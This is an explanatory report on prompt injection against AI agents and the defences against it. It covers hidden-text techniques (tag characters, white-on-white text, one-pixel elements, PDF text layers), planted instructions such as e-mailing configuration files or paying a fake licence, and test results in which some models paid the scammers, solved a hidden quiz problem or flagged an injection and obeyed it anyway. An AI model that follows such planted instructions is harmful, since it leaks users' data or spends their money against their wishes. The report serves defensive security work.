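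AWS also offers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which developers can set to block text that contains tag characters. It blocks the whole text instead of removing the characters, so an e-mail with a Scottish flag emoji might never reach the assistant. AWS advises developers to test the setting on their normal traffic first. Blocking makes sense where tag characters have no legitimate use, as in a form that asks for an invoice number, but it is too strict for a mailbox.

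### Comparing the raw and cleaned text

Microsoft recommends removing tag characters and also treating them as a warning sign. Removing them erases the warning unless the program checks for them first or keeps the original text to compare with the cleaned version.

In that arrangement, the model receives only the cleaned text, while ordinary software records which code points were removed and where they were. Their pattern is more informative than the presence of an invisible character alone, as the cases in this table show.

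| Text | Difference between the raw and cleaned versions |
|---|---|
| Welsh flag | Six tag characters directly after a black flag |
| Loan e-mails of February | Single tag characters inside ordinary words |
| Invoice fraud of October | A run of tag characters as long as a sentence |
| Persian word | One non-joiner between two Persian letters |

A short program can tell these apart by position and length. It does not need to interpret the text, so nothing written in the e-mail can override the check. It can let the flag and the Persian word through and hold the other two for a person to review.

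Keeping the raw text also limits the damage from cleaning. If the user asks the agent to forward a message or save a file, the software can use the original, with its flags and joiners intact. But the agent must not be able to open the raw version with another tool, or the cleaning achieves nothing. Forwarding the original also passes any hidden text to the recipient's assistant, so the software should forward it only after the comparison has found nothing suspicious.

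The comparison works less well in languages that use joiners often. Every Persian e-mail will differ from its cleaned version, so people will soon learn to ignore a rule that reports any difference. Flag emoji caused the same problem, on a smaller scale, for Microsoft's first search rule.

### Making the characters visible

Software can also show people the hidden characters without changing the text, so nothing is lost. The warning that GitHub (2025) introduced in May 2025 tells readers to open the file in an editor that displays hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and to check that the characters are necessary. But the reader has to decide which characters are necessary, and this is difficult for a programmer who finds joiners in a translation into a language they do not know.

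A commenter on Language Log proposed a blunter solution, which was for browsers and other programs to show tag characters as gibberish instead of hiding them. Recipients of the loan e-mails would then have seen a strange mark in the middle of "funding", and the hidden sentence in a skill or rules file would have been hard to miss. Software that supports the three flags could still draw them correctly and show gibberish only for tag characters outside a flag.

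This helps people who look at the text before an agent does, but it doesn't help an agent that processes mail as it arrives. It would also have failed in October, because the page layout hid the part of the e-mail where the gibberish would have appeared.

A character filter would have removed that sentence only because the fraudsters had written it in tag characters, and would have let through an instruction in ordinary letters. AWS tells developers to keep their other defences against prompt injection for a narrower reason: an attacker might get broken pieces of tag characters past the filter and ask the model to reassemble them.

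## Text hidden by page layout

A document's layout or structure can hide a sentence written entirely in ordinary letters, so a filter for unusual characters won't detect it.

### Ways to hide ordinary letters

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists the main methods of hiding text in web pages and PDFs. An author can give text the same colour as the background, shrink it until it looks like a thin line, make it transparent, cover it with a picture or place it beyond the edge of the page. Both formats also let an author keep a passage in the file without displaying it. A font can also hide text if it is designed to show every letter as a blank.

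E-mails can also hide text, because many contain both a formatted and a plain-text version, and the mail program displays only one. In TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?*, Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint described recent attacks in which the two versions were completely different. An assistant that reads the plain-text version may then receive an instruction that the recipient never sees.

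Hidden text is also common in legitimate documents. Web designers hide menus and answers until someone clicks to open them, and they add labels that only blind visitors' screen readers read aloud. Many scanned books have an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable. Removing all hidden text, unlike removing tag characters, would take useful material out of many pages.

### Six instructions on a page about bins

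In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a test of the AI agents he runs at home. On 15 September he briefly published a fake council page about bin collections, with six instructions for any AI that read it: write a file, run a command, create a task, e-mail his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the £52 subscription was free. He put each in a different place, one of them in plain view.

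| Where the instruction was | An ordinary use of that place | Reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the page's source | Programmers' notes to one another | No |
| Block switched off by the layout | Menus that open on a click | Yes |
| White text on a white background | Hardly any | Yes |
| Alternative text of an image | Describing the image to blind readers | No |
| Element one pixel in size | Labels for screen readers | Yes |
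| Visible note to AI assistants | Advice to coding assistants in software manuals | Yes |

The program that extracted the text ignored the layout, so four of the six instructions reached the model looking just like the collection days. It dropped the other two only because they were in comments and alternative text, which are stored differently from the rest of the page's text. A different program might have kept them.

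Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send mail. In all three cases, the AI gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He then checked his system and found no new file, task, e-mail or agent.

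He does not rely on this result, because the next page will use different words. Separate software in his system blocks risky actions once an agent has read a page, but there was nothing for it to block in this test.

### A problem missing from the printed quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used a PDF instead of a web page. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second had extra material, including a sixth problem (a simple quadratic equation), in its text layer, the machine-readable text used to search a PDF or copy from it. Howard gave each version to two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, in fresh sessions and asked for a complete answer sheet.

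Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. When given the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem and noted that it was not part of the visible quiz. Claude wrote that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex solved it even though it wrote on its answer sheet that it treated notes directed at an AI as content, not as instructions.

The text layer also contained requests addressed to an AI, such as one to identify its maker and version. Neither assistant visibly complied with these requests. Both seem to have judged the hidden passages by their content. A request for the model's identity looked out of place in a quiz, while another equation looked like part of the job. Both assistants knew the equation was hidden, but neither took this as a reason to leave it out or ask first.

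The harm here is slight because a teacher who reads Claude's note can delete the extra answer. It would be greater if the agent had been buying the items on a list. Howard ran each version only once per assistant and did not control how either assistant processed the PDF. His test, like Saxton's, is a single author's demonstration. The two tests show that text hidden by layout reaches current assistants, but they do not measure how often assistants act on it.

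### How common it is on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and reviewed the matches to exclude articles that only discussed it. With two smaller sources added, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70 per cent were in places that browsers never display, mostly the technical headers that a server sends with a page. Page layout hid many of the others, and in total about 87 per cent were invisible to people.

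That total may be slightly too high. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, but many people can read text a little below that. The number of injections is a lower bound, though, because a search for known English phrases misses anything worded differently.

Most of these injections had purposes other than theft. About 4,000 instructed AI systems not to reuse the site's content, 3,000 were meant to make bots reveal themselves, and about 1,500 promoted a person, product or website.

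The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

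Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to its lack of the markup that can show a model that a sentence is hidden. The low rates for the two longest formats are partly misleading, because many pages were too long for the smaller models to process. The rate for plain text may also be too low, because that format leaves out the server's headers, so some of the 100 injections presumably never reached the model.

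Recognising an injection did not always prevent the damage. In six cases the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

### Payment scams and phishing

The two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, which Infosecurity Magazine reported on 6 July 2026, were clearly criminal. Hidden text in the fake software manual told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a simulated means of payment and no spending limit, and four of them paid for the licence.

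There is no good evidence that any real agent paid the scammers. Their cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media none matched the amount the page requested. Zscaler thinks the larger payments may have come from earlier attacks. One of its directors, Amit Banker, suspects the scammers kept the price low so that it would fall within an agent's spending limit.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, using its name under a different top-level domain. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake as the official site and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could also see the real site. When they could not see the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. Chrome's comparison with popular domains similarly depends on having the original domain to compare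 against.

According to Mascellino, the October 2026 phishing e-mail that Barracuda reported looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, which mail filters cannot easily inspect. If the recipient overlooked the message, hidden text could make their AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no case in which the hidden text worked.

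Barracuda named four common ways of hiding such instructions: comments in the source, invisible styling, encoded data and zero-width characters. A filter for unusual characters would catch only the zero-width characters. The company had reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking e-mails more than a year earlier, in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025).

Attacks on mail filters seem far more common than attacks on assistants. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that Barracuda found over a million phishing e-mails with extra text meant to mislead AI-based filters.

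### Giving the model what a person sees

For an agent, the closest counterpart to a browser's display policy is to give the model only what a person would see. Software opens the page in a browser, takes a screenshot and passes it to a model that can read images. It can also extract the text from the screenshot with optical character recognition (OCR) and give the model that text. Microsoft's mail filter already uses an image of the message for one of its checks.

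This would have removed Howard's sixth problem and five of Saxton's six instructions, leaving only the visible note. It also removes tag characters. Nobody has to list the ways of hiding text in advance, because the method depends only on the result.

A screenshot also omits everything that honest authors keep out of sight, including alternative text and answers that appear only after a click. Losing the alternative text matters most when the agent works for a blind person, who may need the description more than the image. A screenshot covers a single screen, so the software has to scroll through a long page or divide it into several pictures.

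Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, measured some other drawbacks of giving a model pictures instead of text. On a set of long-document tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 90 per cent of the time when it received text, but 14 per cent when each document was drawn as one tall picture, largely because Anthropic's interface rejected pictures above a certain height. Splitting the documents into pages raised the figure to 99 per cent.

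Reading errors were harder to avoid. The same model copied ordinary words from pictures almost perfectly, but got 7 per cent of the items containing digits or addresses wrong. Across the models tested, many of these mistakes were in long numbers, where a model might miscount a row of zeros. Such errors would make pictures unreliable for bank transfers. When Haiku edited programs, the proportion of edits that failed because it hadn't copied the existing code exactly rose from 0.8 to 37.4 per cent. It could often try again, so the share of programming tasks it completed fell only from 66 to 57 per cent. Pictures raised the bill by 26 to 55 per cent, depending on the model and the task.

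Some models are also worse at combining information from different passages when the document is a picture instead of text. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions whose answers combined two passages. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 59 to 37 when the document was a picture, while the scores of three other models did not drop.

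A picture of a page only approximates what a person sees, because models can read text that people overlook. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested could detect nearly white letters on a white background. The website can also recognise an agent and send it a different page. The picture would then accurately show a page that no human visitor receives.

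### Comparing the text with the picture

Murray's tool, also called PhantomLint, uses the picture to check the text instead of replacing it:

1. It extracts the text of a PDF or web page and looks for passages that resemble known injections.
2. For each one, it draws the part of the page where the passage should appear.
3. It blurs faint areas, so that OCR does not pick up letters that a person would miss, and then reads the picture.
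4. If the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the picture, it reports them as hidden.

Murray made 26 test documents covering every method he had listed, including the blank font, and the tool found the hidden instruction in all of them. Across 3,402 documents, it raised false alarms on about one in a thousand. It also found real hidden instructions in CVs, academic papers and theses. In most of these CVs, the instruction was for the model to recommend the applicant. One paper contained an instruction meant to expose reviewers who had let an AI write their review.

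This approach keeps the legitimate hidden text and avoids most reading errors, because the model still works from the original text. It can miss hidden text that does not resemble an injection. Howard's quadratic equation looks like any other quiz question, so the tool would probably have skipped it in the first step. Comparing every passage would catch the equation, but it would take longer and also report every closed menu and screen-reader label.

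### Instructions in plain view

None of these methods removes an instruction that people can see. Saxton's visible note would appear in the picture, so PhantomLint would find no mismatch between the picture and the text. The same goes for Zscaler's fake manual, which also displayed its payment request openly to catch human programmers. People often miss visible text too, particularly when they have sent an agent so they don't have to read the page.

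*AdInject* (2025) tested this with malicious advertisements on simulated websites. An agent based on GPT-4o clicked on the advertisement in 73 per cent of cases when it received an outline of the page's structure, and in 94 per cent when it also received a screenshot. For Claude 3.7, the figures were 38 and 67 per cent. The screenshot may have made the advertisement more prominent. Both models are now old, and the comparison did not include agents that received only a screenshot.

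Other experiments have compared text with pictures of the same text and found that models are less likely to obey a command in a picture. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that relies on this difference, which they call Pictionary. It draws all the text an agent receives from outside as black letters on a white background. If the software extracted a hidden white-on-white sentence, Pictionary would make it legible rather than remove it.

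The researchers tested it with attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on theirs. For simulated banking tasks, the table shows the share of attack goals that at least one attack achieved.

| Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
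| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Pictures helped three of the six models resist attacks much better. They made little difference for the two models that already resisted most attacks, and Gemini still resisted almost none.

Failure to read the pictures does not fully explain why the models resisted the commands in them. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly copied out more than 90 per cent of the commands to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format, but it obeyed only 38 per cent of the marker commands and 58 per cent of the format commands. With Qwen, the researchers also used OCR to turn the pictures back into text. Qwen obeyed 71 per cent of these two kinds of command in the original text, 42 per cent in the OCR text and 1 per cent in the pictures. Software that uses OCR therefore removes hidden text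 but loses much of the extra resistance to visible commands that pictures provide.

That resistance also varied with the command. Qwen rarely added a marker when a picture told it to, but it replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase in 78 per cent of cases. Larger type made such attacks more successful, so a developer who enlarges the letters to prevent reading errors may weaken the protection. When up to eight attempts with different wordings were allowed, most of the advantage of pictures disappeared for Qwen, and for Gemini on two of the three kinds of command.

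An attacker can also supply an image from the start. Chen, Tsai and colleagues report that a slightly altered image made an agent overwrite one of its own instruction files, and that such attacks can succeed where text-based ones fail. Pictionary does not protect against this, because the attack is already an image, which is what the defence would have turned it into.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models follow instructions in text more readily than instructions in pictures because developers mostly train them to follow written instructions and to describe pictures. To test this, they trained three models on harmless instructions drawn as pictures. Attacks through pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training included no attacks. The researchers expect a similar effect in models trained to operate a computer from screenshots, which are the models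 most likely to receive web pages as pictures.

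## Approved sites and limited permissions for agents

Filters and pictures are meant to keep a hidden instruction from reaching the model or persuading it. In case these fail, makers of browsing agents also limit which sites the agent can use and what it can do there.

### Sources, destinations and actions

Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of an agent that collects invoices from several suppliers' websites and enters the amounts in a spreadsheet. Suppose one of the sites contains a hidden instruction and the agent obeys it. The harm depends on what the agent may read, where it may send data and which actions it may take. A list of any of these permissions is called an allowlist, but each kind of list prevents different harms.

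| What the list approves | What it stops once the agent has obeyed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of content | The agent cannot fetch the user's mail or bank statements if they are not on the list | The agent can misuse everything it has already read |
| Destinations for data | The agent cannot send the invoices to a stranger's server | It can post them on an approved site where the attacker can read them |
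| Actions | The agent cannot pay, delete files or sign in | It can enter a false amount in the spreadsheet, because that is its job |

A list of approved sources is most useful before an attack, because it keeps the agent away from other pages. The invoice fraud of October 2026 relied on an agent forwarding a message within the company, so stopping it would have required a rule about which actions the agent could take.

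To open a web page, a browser sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain data. An agent that is only allowed to read web pages may therefore still leak a login code by opening a link that includes it.

### Google's agent in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent based on Google's Gemini model that clicks and types in the user's own browser. For each task, the design sorts origins (roughly, individual sites) into two sets. The agent can read sites in both sets, but it can click and type only on those in the second. Those are also the only sites to which it can pass what it reads. A separate component, which never sees the content of web pages, decides which sites the task requires.

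As of December 2025, Google planned for Chrome to leave frames from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, out of what the model receives. This would block many malicious advertisements without anyone having to recognise them. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act and did not yet limit what it could read.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a short description of the action but not the page, so text hidden in the page cannot reach it directly. Google Cloud describes the same critic in a later account of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. The critic is well suited to catching an agent that starts sending e-mail while shopping for a T-shirt. It is less likely to detect that hidden text influenced which T-shirt the agent chose, because the user did ask the agent to buy one.

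The critic also checks whether a new site is relevant before the agent opens it. If the model wrote the address itself, the address must also pass a fixed rule that allows only known public addresses.

Chrome asks for the user's consent in three situations:

- before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services
- before it signs in with Google Password Manager, which does not give the model direct access to the passwords
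- before it makes a purchase, sends a message or does something else with serious consequences

Chrome can check a site against a list every time, but it is less certain that the agent will pause before a purchase or message. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause."

### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's agent is a browser extension that uses the accounts the user is already logged into. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. In automatic mode, the default in the newer version of the side panel, a safety check reviews each action and, if it looks dangerous, blocks it or asks the user. In the third mode, Claude acts without asking, and no automatic check reviews its actions.

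In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information, grant another service access or change its permission settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, it also asks before opening financial sites and cannot open sites with adult or pirated content. It can open most other sites unless an organisation's administrator restricts it to an allowlist.

Chrome's agent gets a new set of sites for each task. A Claude user can instead choose "Always allow actions on this site", which stays in effect until the user revokes it. This lasting permission is convenient, but a hidden instruction could exploit it weeks after the user granted it for something else. Claude would still have to ask before downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

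Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about purchases. The permissions guide lists them among the actions Claude may never take, but the company's announcement of the new side panel says that Claude asks before making one. A customer relying on the ban could find that Claude is able to make purchases with approval.

The guide also prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content". This differs from the other prohibitions because ordinary software can recognise a download or a payment form, but it cannot reliably determine whether an action originated with the user or with a page, which is why prompt injection remains unsolved. Taken literally, the rule would also prevent useful work, such as following a supplier's directions for finding an invoice.

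### Which links an agent may open unasked

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why letting an agent open links only to well-known sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link that starts at a trusted domain can end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

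ChatGPT instead checks whether the exact address was already public:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent wants to open a link by itself, software looks for the full address in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it without asking.
4. If not, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

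An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the agent adds a login code to the end of a known address, the new address fails the check. Like a password manager, the software looks for an exact match and does not have to judge reputation.

OpenAI uses the same mechanism for navigation in its Atlas browser and for searches by its Deep Research agent. The mechanism can show the user the information about to be sent and ask for confirmation, or it can block the transfer.

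The check protects only against leaks through the address. OpenAI states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy, so the agent can open a public page without asking even if the page contains a hidden instruction. Rehberger adds in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that small leaks remain possible and that some of OpenAI's developers may not know to use the check.

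### Strangers' text on approved sites

Approving a source means assuming that a site's owner is responsible for what appears there, but many sites also publish text by other people. A shop has customer reviews, a shared folder has files from outside the company, and a mailbox contains mostly messages from other people. Rehberger's attack on Copilot, which used a flaw that Microsoft has since fixed, began with an e-mail in a mailbox that the assistant was supposed to read.

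Parker names user reviews as one way for an injection to reach Chrome's agent, and Google prioritizes social media posts and advertisements in its automated tests. Anthropic advises users to avoid sites with content from unknown people, but few could follow this advice for long, since it rules out most online shops and forums. Anthropic also recommends that administrators begin with a restrictive allowlist. This helps more, though a company's own support system is also full of messages from customers.

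Mozilla's approval of registries had a similar weakness, because approving .org also covered labels that the .org registry did not control. The boundary is even harder to draw for an agent, since paragraphs at the same address can have different authors.

Anthropic's extension once had a flaw of this kind. It accepted requests from any subdomain of claude.ai, including one that ran another company's buggy code. According to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, a victim only had to visit a malicious page, without clicking anything or seeing a permission prompt. The mistake was more serious than trusting a shop's reviews, because the extension treated these subdomains as sources of instructions. Version 1.0.41 fixed the problem.

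Separating text by author would be more precise than approving whole sites. A shop's software distinguishes product descriptions from reviews, but the agent usually receives both in a single page. Until sites pass on that distinction in a form that agents can trust, an agent limited to a short list of reputable sites will still read text written by strangers.

### What the attack rates measure

Anthropic has published attack-success rates for its browser agent since the first trial in August 2025. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without extra protection and 11.2 per cent with it. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called the second figure "a catastrophic failure rate". For a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported 8.0 per cent for the model alone and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. Anthropic's safety guide now lists a rate of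 less than 0.08 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures do not form a single trend, because the tests changed along with the models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the most detailed recent results. They cover 110 test environments, each containing an attack that the model was certain to encounter. Professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each newer model faced every attack ten times, and a program checked whether it did what the attacker wanted.

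| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments affected | Successful attempts in automatic mode | Environments affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Automatic mode also scans incoming text for injections and checks outgoing actions. The product always scans incoming text, so no customer uses the version without safeguards. Anthropic judged all the successful attacks to be low severity.

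When a safety filter detects a request about hacking or biology, an older model takes over from Fable 5.1. This had happened in the sessions that produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks, so most of the failures were the older model's. The combined figure is still the relevant one, because it makes no difference to an attacker which model follows the instructions.

None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, which is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27 per cent, by the rule of thumb used for the University of Washington's traffic. But ten attempts at the same attack are not independent. Counting only the 110 environments raises the limit to about 2.7 per cent, and both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

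A determined attacker would also adapt to the safeguards. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". For coding agents, it reports a harsher test by the security company Gray Swan, which trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without the scan of incoming text, 56.87 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and all of these successes came from the older model that takes over certain requests. With the scan, the rate fell to 12.80 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

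Real attackers can rarely practise on the exact task they want to disrupt, so these percentages are too high to use as a forecast. They do show how much the result depends on the attacker. The system card has no equivalent test for browsing.

In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI had published them only for connections to other services, and Google had published none. Parker describes how Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated websites but gives no success rate. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar programme for its browser.

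Anthropic's card includes a comparison by Gray Swan, based on 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. With up to 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1. The figure was 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the rest. The comparison covers coding, tool use and computer use, but not browser agents running with all their product's safeguards.

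None of these rates measures how much a list of approved sites or destinations reduces the harm after an attack succeeds. An agent that obeys one hidden instruction in a hundred might be safe enough if it can only read public pages, but too dangerous if it can make payments.

### Consent without the reason

A request for consent shows the user the action the agent proposes but usually not what prompted it. Suppose the agent in the October invoice fraud had asked whether to forward the message to accounts payable. The controller could have seen that the address was inside the company and that invoices normally go there. The hidden sentence would not have been on the screen, so the controller might well have thought the agent had sensibly come up with the suggestion itself.

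People can judge an agent's request for approval better when the action does not fit the task. Someone who asked for a summary of the morning's mail has good reason to refuse a payment to a stranger. It also helps when the confirmation prompt shows details, as OpenAI's does when it displays the data about to be sent. It would help if the prompt also listed the pages and messages the agent had read since the user's last request. The user would then know that a stranger's e-mail might have led to the proposed action, even without seeing the hidden text.

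People can approve even a good permission prompt out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

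An experiment by Anthropic is more revealing because it counted only dangerous commands. Hyrax, a website for software developers, reports that human testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Even at the beginning, the testers let through about five in every six dangerous commands. Fatigue made this worse but was not the main problem, so asking less often would have a limited effect. The study concerned coding rather than browsing, and Anthropic used the results to argue for making the classifier the default. The classifier also missed 116 commands, so using it does not justify removing the other limits.

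The same report says that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of these rejections must be ordinary disagreements about how to write a program, but they suggest that people read plans more carefully. A plan has another advantage if the agent writes it before opening any untrusted page, because hidden text cannot yet have influenced it. (Jules had already read the hidden request when it drew up its plan.)

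The older version of Claude's side panel asked users to approve a plan listing the websites it would use. The newer version does not, and in manual mode it asks them to approve each action instead. Anthropic's own figures suggest that people are worse at judging individual actions than plans.

### Look-alike domains

Neither Anthropic's system card nor Google's description of Chrome's agent reports a test of whether an agent notices a look-alike domain, and no independent test has been found. The closest work, by Miao and colleagues, measured whether AI systems retrieved pages from imitation addresses. It did not test whether a model would notice the imitation before typing something into the page.

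Some permissions help even if the model notices nothing. If software compares addresses exactly, a user's approval of the real site does not extend to an imitation. In manual mode, Claude would have to ask again, and the user would have to spot the difference in the name, the same task people faced in 2001. In automatic mode, the outcome depends on whether the safety check finds the action suspicious.

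Passwords are better protected than card numbers and uploaded documents, which are not tied to one domain. Chrome's agent signs in through Google Password Manager, and Claude users can have 1Password fill in their login details without showing them to the model. If these password managers require the exact domain, as they do for people, they will not fill in a password when an agent is on a fake site.

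OpenAI's link check was not designed for look-alike domains and would do little against them. If the crawler has already recorded a public page on one, the agent can open it without asking the user.
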